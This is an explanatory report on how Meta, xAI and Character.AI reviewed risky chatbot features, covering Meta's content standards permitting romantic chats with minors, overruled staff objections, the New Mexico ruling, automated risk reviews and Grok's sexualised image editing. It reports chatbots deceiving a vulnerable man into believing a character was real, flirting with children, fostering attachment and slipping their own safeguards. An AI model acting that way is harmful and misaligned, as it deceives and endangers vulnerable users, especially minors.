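Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had more than 200 pages of rules on what its chatbots could say, and these allowed romantic conversations with children. Around early 2024, senior safety and policy staff had objected to parts of the company's plans for romantic chatbots. Meta removed that permission from the rules in August 2025, after a reporter asked about it. In January 2026, ten days before a trial began in New Mexico, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters.

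These characters have names and personalities, and many act as companions. Meta introduced 28 of them in autumn 2023, often with help from celebrities, and deleted them less than a year later. Users have made most of the later ones from Meta's template. Meta also offers a general assistant called Meta AI. Until the suspension, Meta's chatbots were open to users aged 13 and over.

### How a content standard works

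A content standard is a written guide to what a chatbot may say. It lists situations with sample replies, each marked acceptable or unacceptable. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained Meta's standard, told Tech Policy Press that both employees and contract workers who train the models consulted it.

Suppose a contractor has to rate a love scene that a chatbot wrote with a user who gave her age as 14. The contractor's own opinion hardly matters, because the reply passes if the firm's standard lists a similar one as acceptable. Such ratings help to train the model, and after many of them it will treat love scenes with 14-year-olds as allowed. If testers use the same standard to decide what counts as a failure, the model will also pass its tests, including any that could block a launch.

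Whoever approves the standard therefore approves the behaviour of every chatbot that the firm trains with it. This approval can come long before a launch, when there is no finished product to examine. A reviewer who objects to the love scene later, for example during Meta's general review of product risks, has to challenge a rule that the firm's lawyers and engineers have already accepted. An approver can also easily miss a bad rule in a 200-page document.

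### "GenAI: Content Risk Standards"

Reuters described the standards in two articles on 14 August 2025, which appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page of prizewinning work, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Reuters did not name the approvers. The standards were meant to set a minimum, since the document noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

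Meta's guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one sample of acceptable role play with a minor, the chatbot led the user to a bed. Another sample allowed it to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The guidelines prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As quoted by Reuters, that limit did not cover users aged 13 to 17, the only minors Meta officially allowed to use the chatbots.

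Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualised children, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently, as Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* also reports. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* gives a different explanation from a company representative, who had told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples and not actual policy.

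The claim that the examples were only hypothetical is weak, because contractors apply a standard like this by comparing real replies with them. A mistake is more plausible, since staff can easily copy one wrong word from version to version, and Snap also blamed an error when its risk assessment showed a high risk to teenagers. But Meta's mistake would have to include a general permission, several sample replies and a limit on the same subject. In March 2024, Meta employees had also written that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18. Someone at Meta probably intended to allow romance with teenagers, though perhaps not the sample about the eight-year-old.

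Meta removed the passages that allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. It kept the provisions on romantic role play with adults and on false information. One reply listed as acceptable described healing crystals as a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. It was allowed because Meta had no policy that required information to be accurate. Stone said Meta was still revising the document, but the company declined to give Reuters the new version.

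The standards also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, so a chatbot could do either without an approver having endorsed it. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke, exchanged messages with a Meta character called "Big sis Billie". It told him it was real and gave him a made-up address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

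### The objections of early 2024

The public knows about the staff's objections because of a lawsuit. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. When he later sought records about chatbots, Meta argued that providing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won that dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025. A filing with internal emails and messages about the chatbots became public on 26 January 2026.

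Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the main exchanges. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that let adults create romantic characters presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, replied that safety staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Both were writing about the age of the characters, and in these messages they did not address romantic chatbots for teenage users.

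Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, did discuss teenage users in an email that Reuters does not date. He thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked. He also thought a public backlash was inevitable.

In March 2024, another employee told a colleague that staff had argued strongly for letting parents turn off generative AI, including the chatbots. But the managers in charge of generative AI had resisted, the employee wrote, "stating Mark decision", meaning a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The employees' messages about romantic chatbots for under-18s date from the same month.

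Reuters dates the chatbots' release to early 2024, so staff raised at least some of these concerns before the launch or close to it. Sinha, Davis and Clegg were much more senior than most of the people known to have objected at other firms. They led Meta's work on child safety, general safety and policy, while Google's two reviewers worked under the manager who revised their evaluation.

### What Zuckerberg opposed and what he allowed

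The documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. They show his position only as other people recorded it.

| Issue | Zuckerberg's recorded position | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit conversations with teenagers | Opposed them, at least for younger teenagers | An unnamed employee, February 2024 |
| Adults' romances with characters presented as under 18 | Opposed them | The same employee |
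| "Racier" conversations about sex for adults | Wanted to allow them | A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 |
| Proposed restrictions on the chatbots | Wanted Meta to be "less restrictive" | The same summary |
| Parental controls to turn the chatbots off | Rejected them | Two employees, March 2024 |

According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg also wanted to present the policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship". Reuters, citing the documents, reports that he approved minors' access to the companions although safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual interactions.

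Zuckerberg is recorded as agreeing with Sinha and Davis about characters presented as under 18. Their objection counts as *changed* if he gave his direction in response to it, although the change may have been mostly on paper. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots still included overtly sexualised underage characters, even though Zuckerberg and the heads of safety had apparently all opposed such characters for more than a year.

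Zuckerberg's recorded opposition covered explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but not necessarily explicit conversations with 17-year-olds or romantic ones with 14-year-olds. The standards that Reuters obtained permitted much of what his opposition did not clearly cover. Nobody has shown that he approved those standards or knew about their worst examples. But an employee who knew only his recorded views would have had little reason to think that romance with teenagers was forbidden.

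The evidence on parental controls is secondhand, because it comes from an employee repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to cite the chief executive. At OpenAI, according to Mira Murati, Sam Altman attributed a decision to the legal department that it had not made. The reported Meta messages don't show anyone checking the managers' account with Zuckerberg.

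Two people told Reuters that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded the managers of generative AI products for releasing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Their account is consistent with the meeting summary and makes the employee's message believable.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. The documents do show both instructions, and a litigant did choose the extracts. But in the statements Reuters quotes, Stone did not deny that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. Meta has its full records and could supply any missing context.

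Meta *overruled* the staff who wanted parental controls, and also Clegg if he sent his email before the release. His concern was broader than theirs, since parental controls would have protected only teenagers whose parents used them.

### Changes before the trial

Journalists' questions led Meta to remove the rules on romance with children. The company itself said it had struck the passages after Reuters asked about them. Staff objections in 2024 had not kept such rules out of the document, and neither had an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article that described chatbots engaging in sexual role play with users of all ages. Horwitz had the written rules, which are much harder for a company to explain away than a chatbot's bad reply, because it can blame a reply on a fault in the model or a user's trick.

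*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta then responded to criticism by promising further restrictions: it would update its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors. Legislators had joined the criticism by then. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), the Republican senator Josh Hawley had announced an investigation, asked who had approved the policies and demanded every version of the standards by 19 September.

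The Democratic senator Edward Markey urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. He had already asked for this in September 2023, around the time Meta introduced its first characters, but the company kept offering chatbots to teenagers. Both senators added to the pressure on Meta in 2025, though their best evidence came from Reuters' reporting.

In October 2025 Meta announced the parental controls that its staff had wanted. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could instead block particular characters, and would learn what their children discussed without seeing the full conversations. Meta planned to introduce the controls early in 2026.

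The plan was narrower than the one staff had described in March 2024. They had wanted parents to be able to turn off generative AI, but Meta's new controls would not let parents turn off its assistant. Staff proposed parental controls early, but their arguments don't explain why Meta accepted the idea 19 months after they wrote about its rejection. During those months, the press coverage, the Senate inquiry and New Mexico's lawsuit all put pressure on Meta over its chatbots. Their separate effects can't be measured, but together they probably led Meta to change its position.

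On 23 January 2026, before those controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps worldwide "in the coming weeks", according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The suspension also applied to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers. Teenagers could still use the assistant (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that Meta planned a new version of the characters for teenagers that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

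Meta announced the suspension three days before the internal messages became public and ten days before the trial. The lawsuit is the most likely explanation for that timing, although Meta has not said so. Meta presented the suspension as a way to keep its promise on parental controls, and it may not have finished them in time, but it had already offered companions to teenagers without such controls for about two years. The launch therefore counts as *reversed after launch*, at least for teenagers and for as long as the suspension lasts.

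### What the New Mexico court found and ordered

A jury decided in March 2026 that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law, and set penalties of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ruled on 6 August that it had, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment. Both sums mainly concern social media. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) has 201 numbered paragraphs, of which only four deal with chatbots.

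In the first of them, the judge found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He cited Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and that this was dangerous for users under 18. The judge did not estimate how often such interactions happened or identify a child whom a chatbot had harmed.

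He criticised Meta's defence more sharply. The company had spent much of both trials explaining that teenagers often got round its age checks and other safety tools. Yet Meta, he wrote, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use, with harm to users or others, was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

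The order on chatbots has two parts:

- Meta must "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from engaging in romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots.
- It must also prohibit and prevent adults in New Mexico from using a chatbot in a way that simulates or discusses a sexualised or romantic interaction with someone under 18.

The first part goes well beyond the position recorded for Zuckerberg in February 2024, because it covers romance as well as explicit sex and protects every user under 18. The second part resembles what Sinha and Davis had wanted a month earlier. It may be too broad, because the word "discusses", read literally, could cover an adult who asks a chatbot how to report child abuse, which the judge presumably did not intend.

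Meta's own policies, as Stone described them in 2025, already banned sexualised role play between adults and minors. The order matters because Meta can't quietly rewrite it the way it can rewrite a content standard. The order also requires Meta to prevent these conversations, which a written ban won't do if Meta enforces it inconsistently.

In these paragraphs the judge did not mention the content standards, the staff's objections or Zuckerberg, so he did not decide who had overruled whom. The staff messages still support his view that the misuse was foreseeable. Clegg had warned colleagues that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions, so Meta had less reason to be surprised than its lawyers suggested.

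The order is limited to five years and to New Mexico. The judge excluded WhatsApp from his orders because it does not recommend people or content to teenagers, but Meta also offers chatbots there. Meta must treat users as minors if it believes they are under 18, unless they verify their age. But the judge called the age checks he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient", and a teenager who passes as an adult may escape the ban on romance.

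The judge also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because he found the proposed role too vague. Instead, Meta must report on its compliance every six months, and the state can return to court if the company falls short. Outsiders will therefore depend heavily on Meta's own account of how well it prevents these conversations.

Under the judgment, the five-year period stops running during any appeal if Meta posts a supersedeas bond, a financial guarantee that normally suspends a judgment's enforcement. An appeal could therefore delay the court's protections for teenagers without shortening them, and teenagers would meanwhile have to rely on whatever limits Meta chose to keep.

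### Teenagers' access in late 2026

In July 2026 Meta said it would add another control, alerting parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). The announcement came after the second trial but three weeks before the ruling, so the judge had not ordered it. The litigation may have encouraged Meta to act, but so may broader concern about chatbots and suicide, including the lawsuits against OpenAI.

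In October, Meta added parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about but can't read the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that parents can also restrict a teenager's activity in the app and that Meta is offering the tools worldwide.

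The New Mexico order required Meta to prevent certain conversations. It did not require these supervision tools, which give parents part of the job of noticing and stopping those conversations. Other legal pressure may also have contributed to the October change. *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, which Meta published on 26 August 2026, announced a deal with 51 attorneys general on support for teenagers. No public evidence shows that a new internal objection prompted the October change. But the change gave parents some control over the app for Meta's assistant, which the company had left out of its plan a year earlier, and brought Meta closer to what its staff had asked for by March 2024.

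## Meta: automating product risk reviews

The dispute over romantic chatbots reached some of Meta's most senior staff, but the company changes its products too often for them to examine every launch. Until 2025, human reviewers had to clear nearly all new features and updates. Meta then began handing most of that work to software, and planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under that plan, many launches could go ahead without human review.

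### The human reviews

Meta called these checks privacy and integrity reviews. Privacy reviewers asked whether a change could expose people's data, and integrity reviewers checked for dangers such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Staff also considered possible harm to minors. No update could go out to Meta's billions of users until risk assessors had approved it, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

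Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 describes the privacy part in more detail. Privacy experts from several departments examined each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed about a risk or a safeguard, they had to take the dispute to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive. A later check confirmed that engineers had built the agreed safeguards. Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, and had already begun speeding up the work by reusing decisions from similar projects.

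On paper, a privacy reviewer who objected therefore had a route to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta does not say how many disputes reached him or how he decided them.

### What the Federal Trade Commission orders require

The privacy reviews have a legal basis in two FTC orders. The first, printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (2012), settled charges that Facebook (now Meta) had misled users about who could see their information. It required Facebook to maintain a written programme to address privacy risks "related to the development and management of new and existing products". Facebook had to consider risks in product design, but the order did not require a separate review of each product.

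After the government accused Facebook of breaking that order, the FTC issued a much more specific one, the *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). It requires the company to conduct a privacy review before "implementing each new or modified product, service, or practice". The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. Meta must also record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

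Meta must write a longer report, called a Privacy Review Statement, for some launches, including completely new products, products directed to minors and products that involve health or financial information. The report must list any safeguards Meta knew about but didn't adopt, and "each reason that those alternates were not implemented". That comes close to a risk acceptance. Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers send these reports, with a list of all privacy decisions, to Zuckerberg and to an independent assessor. The assessor examines the whole programme every two years until 2040 and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

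The order still leaves Meta a lot of freedom. It refers to the "decision or recommendation" that results from a review, so the reviewers may only be advisers. The clause on reviews doesn't require a person to conduct them. It also covers only users' information, so a chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old could pass even a properly conducted privacy review. "Integrity" in the order means protecting data from corruption, not protecting people from violent content or falsehoods.

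In the first report, in 2021, the assessor found the foundations of an effective programme in place but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". In 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. This would have allowed an outsider to hold up every launch at the company, which is more power than any reviewer at the other firms is known to have had. The public version of the order blacks out the problems the assessor found with the privacy reviews themselves.

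Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the 2020 order. The case was ongoing in April 2026, when the US government asked a federal judge to reject Meta's latest request, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

### The questionnaire and the "instant decision"

Before most of the automation began, Meta shifted authority over launches from privacy teams to product teams. In February 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an internal post that gave privacy teams less authority to delay launches. Product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives had complained that the reviews slowed them down. The change moved privacy staff closer to an advisory role.

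Allyn and Bond described the new reviews in May 2025, based on internal documents. A product team completes a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, then receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies the areas of risk and lists the requirements for dealing with them. The team must verify that it has met those requirements before launch. Meta was expanding the system through April and May.

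The same team therefore describes the product, builds the safeguards and confirms that they are in place. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no human has assessed. It did not say how many of these decisions it audits, or whether the audits finish before launch. Meta's *Privacy progress update* covering 2025 adds that continuous checks test whether the standard technical solutions are working.

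Human reviewers no longer look at projects by default, but only if a project involves new risks or the product team asks for more feedback. According to Allyn and Bond, product teams decide whether a project needs human review. This is a weak point, because a team may miss a new risk, or may recognise it and skip the review to avoid a delay.

It is not publicly known who can override the software. The Information's report suggests that a product team can accept a privacy risk that worries the privacy staff, while the slide NPR saw says the team must meet the listed requirements. Neither account explains whether a team can launch with a requirement unmet, or who would grant the exception. Meta's newer edition no longer mentions taking disputes to the chief executive, though the rule may still apply internally.

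### The 90 percent plan

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This could be true even if it automated up to 90 percent of assessments, because a company that reviews more than a thousand items a month probably spends much of its time on small changes that could do little harm.

But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating more than the statement implied, including reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity. Allyn and Bond also report that the system would give most of the approvals for new safety features and critical algorithm updates, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Under the FTC's order, a product directed to minors presents a material privacy risk by definition. Meta could still safely automate reviews of small changes in these areas,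 but only if the questionnaire reliably separates them from major ones.

The European Union has a partly separate process. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep decision-making and oversight for products and user data there. EMARKETER, a market research firm, took this to mean that the changes would not apply to EU risk assessments. Allyn and Bond wrote more cautiously that EU users could be "somewhat insulated" from the changes. Staff in Ireland could still use the same software to make their decisions, although Meta would need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for any high-risk use of data.

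Current and former employees criticised the plan. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta evaluates them on. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition to create higher risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

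Krieger left before the new system existed, so he could not say how well it works. His criticism is still the most persuasive because it is about the incentives of the people who fill in the form, which better software does not change. In its newer edition, Meta says privacy is a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations, which would weaken his point if privacy counts as much as speed.

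Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time", but that people have to check the systems. Krieger also accepted that automation could streamline the reviews, but objected to pushing it too far.

### The British response

In June, UK charities including the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) and the children's charity NSPCC wrote to Ofcom, which enforces the country's Online Safety Act. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta lead for integrity and care, was among the other signatories. They feared "a box-ticking process churned out by untested and unproven AI". The Act requires risk assessments to be "suitable and sufficient". According to The Guardian, the signatories wanted Ofcom to declare that an assessment "wholly or predominantly produced through automation"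 would not normally meet that standard.

Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025). Ofcom said it was reviewing the charities' concerns, and that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. The British law therefore makes a named person responsible for each assessment, which the American clause on privacy reviews does not require. But a signature doesn't show how closely that person read what the software produced. Snap said nobody there noticed a wrong rating in four versions of its risk assessment.

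Whether Meta's denial is accurate may depend on what counts as a decision. If experts write the rules and software applies them to a team's answers, Meta can fairly say that people decided how to treat that kind of risk. But people may not have decided anything about the particular product, and Meta's own slide called the software's output a "decision".

### Job cuts and the evidence from 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company did not specify the number, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), summarising a New York Times article, put it at more than 100. Most of these employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that automation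 had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The Week also cited reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Both accounts could be true, since a tool that makes reviews more consistent also makes them faster.

After the cuts, AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review high-risk or novel products. This division is clearer than the one in the May documents, but it still depends on classifying risk correctly at the start.

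Meta has since extended the system. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) says that AI does a first pass "in most cases" and that experts check it for accuracy. The software fills in documents, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback". He says the results are clear, but he gives no error rate, audit findings or figure for the share of reviews Meta has automated. He also doesn't say whether experts check every result or only a sample.

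The average number of reviews also rose, from 1,400 a month to 1,800 in Meta's newer edition, though some of the increase may come from counting risks other than privacy. At that volume, even a very accurate system lets through many mistakes.

Suppose software handles 1,620 of the 1,800 monthly items (90 percent, the upper end of the 2025 plan) and misses a serious risk in 1 percent of those it handles, a rate invented for illustration. About 16 launches a month, or 194 a year, would then reach users with a serious risk that nobody had identified. If auditors later checked a random one in 20 of the decisions and recognised every miss, they would find about 10 of the 194.

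Human reviewers also miss serious risks. If they would have missed one in 2 percent of the same launches, the software would have halved the number of failures. Meta has published neither rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made its products safer or more dangerous. The independent assessor can judge this better, because Meta has to give it a list of every privacy decision. But the FTC's order limits the assessor to privacy, and no outsider is known to have the same access to Meta's reviews of AI safety or risks to young people.

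### What happens to objections

Under the old system, Meta sent each update to reviewers whose job was to imagine how it could go wrong, and some of them objected. If software clears an update without a reviewer seeing it, there may be no objection to record or overrule. Fewer documented objections at Meta would therefore be poor evidence that its launches had become safer.

The software also depends on the questionnaire, and even an honest answer can leave out a risk. Suppose a team wants a chatbot to bring up things a user said weeks earlier. On the questionnaire, the team says the feature collects no new data, because Meta already stores the conversations. A human reviewer might still think of emotional dependence, but the software will flag it only if someone has already written a question or rule about it.

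Automation makes known concerns harder for teams to dismiss. A human reviewer may be tired or give in to a persuasive product manager, and two reviewers may treat the same feature differently. An automated requirement applies to every team, and if Meta enforces it strictly, it works like a blocking evaluation. Teams receive it early, when the design is still easy to change. The questionnaire should also leave a useful record, because any misleading answer from a team is in writing.

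The same consistency also spreads mistakes. As with Meta's content standards, a bad rule affects everything it covers, not just the one launch that a bad human decision would affect. But once someone finds a bad rule, Meta can correct it for all its products at once.

Meta says senior experts make the critical decisions about new kinds of AI product, then turn those decisions into requirements for later products. The first companion chatbot of a new type would probably still get a human review, but later versions might only have to meet the requirements that came out of it. An expert whose objection to the first version is overruled may not get another chance to object when the team adds memory or a voice. The senior staff who opposed parts of Meta's plans for romantic chatbots would probably have heard about them under the old system or the new one. But a junior reviewer who might once have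 spotted something odd in a routine update now has to find out about the update some other way.

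## xAI and Character.AI: safety limits added after launch

Meta's automated reviews leave a questionnaire and a decision on file. By contrast, no public document shows how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reviewed the riskiest features of its chatbot Grok, or how the startup Character Technologies reviewed Character.AI before opening it to the public in 2022. Both companies added important safety limits only after users were harmed. Staff at xAI had warned about the danger beforehand, but no similar warning from inside Character Technologies has become public.

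### Grok's companions

xAI released its first companion characters in July 2025. They were Ani, a jealous girlfriend drawn in the style of Japanese animation, and Bad Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, they were available to subscribers of the paid SuperGrok plan, and Grok itself described them as able to handle sexual content.

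*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, made public xAI's written instructions for Ani. The instructions told the character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion had to form a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now". Snap had listed emotional reliance on its chatbot as a risk to teenagers, but xAI designed its companions to encourage attachment. In meetings, Musk also promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.

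The Post's reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, the social network that xAI owns. They didn't describe a launch review of the companions or name anyone who approved them, but they reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar teams. xAI's team worked on major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour, so someone may have reviewed Ani, but xAI had very few people to do it.

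xAI made some of the important decisions earlier, in its rules for training. It had told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had dropped that rule, according to two people. It had also asked staff to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and violent content. The waiver alarmed some of them, but the Post doesn't report that they objected to a particular launch.

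OECD's *Grok AI Companions Generate Harmful and Sexualized Content, Raising Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that users quickly discovered the companions were bypassing their own content safeguards. Six months later, Common Sense Media (2026) found that even the companions meant for teenagers became less safe over long conversations. Some began using the adult characters' voices and explicit content with teenagers' accounts.

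### Staff warnings about image editing

The evidence of objections is much stronger for Grok's image tools. Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that users could make sexual images of children or celebrities. Another source told CNN that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk himself about Grok's inappropriate content (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*).

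At least some of these concerns came before the launch that caused the scandal. In November 2025 The Information reported that X's staff feared the image tool could spread illegal or harmful pictures. In December xAI built its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a picture. Because xAI and X were parts of the same company, the warnings count as internal objections, and the company overruled them by launching.

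The people who gave the warnings were at best advisers, with little power to enforce them. According to Gold's sources, X's safety team had almost no oversight of what Grok posted on X and struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. X had also laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

X's existing filters were not designed for the new tool either. Platforms usually find child abuse images by comparing each upload with a database of known illegal pictures. A picture Grok just made is not in the database, so the comparison finds nothing. A filter that checks whether a photo shows a child could have helped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that a company can make the model more cautious when such a scan finds a child, but that this slows the service, uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

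xAI did not have to guess how people would use the editor. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. In June, a post on X about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

Musk was probably responsible for the decision to launch in December, although nobody has reported that he personally approved it. One CNN source said he told staff shortly before the scandal that he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. Around the same time, three leaders announced they were leaving: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality. None of them is quoted giving a reason, so their departures are weak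 evidence of a protest.

A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder. This exaggerates, since xAI had a safety team and a policy against sexualising children, but it is consistent with other accounts that the team had little influence.

Musk, xAI and X did not answer the Post's detailed questions. CNN received only an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". The company has therefore not specifically denied the warnings or explained how it reviewed the feature. The accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to both news organisations. But the accounts agree on the main point, and The Information had reported similar concerns before the scandal.

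### The sexualised images and xAI's restrictions

In late December, users found that they could tag Grok under someone's photo on X and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

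AI Forensics, a European research group, examined more than 20,000 images from the week beginning on Christmas Day and found that 53 percent of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Two percent of the images included people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The two studies measured different things, and both relied on ages estimated from appearance, but they leave little doubt that the problem was widespread.

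xAI responded in stages. On 1 January one of its employees told a user that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. Two days later Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users. By 9 January the company had limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Victims and lawmakers called this step "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, because anyone willing to pay could continue.

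On 14 January the company said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. The block covered all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reported that CNN had already noticed changes in the account's responses. But a related ban on creating such images applied only where they were illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app.

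The launch therefore counts as only partly *reversed*. Public anger and the threat of legal action explain the timing better than the staff's warnings do, because the company had those warnings before it launched.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The complaints were broader and included images of children in sexual poses or minimal clothing. He also said "adversarial hacking" of prompts could sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, but Grok had complied with plain requests from many users. During the scandal, daily downloads of the app from 1 to 19 January were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December. xAI started recruiting more safety staff afterwards.

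### The Digital Services Act and the duty to assess first

British and European regulators acted within weeks. Ofcom made what it called "urgent contact" with Musk's companies, then opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own in late January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

Article 34 of that Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find.

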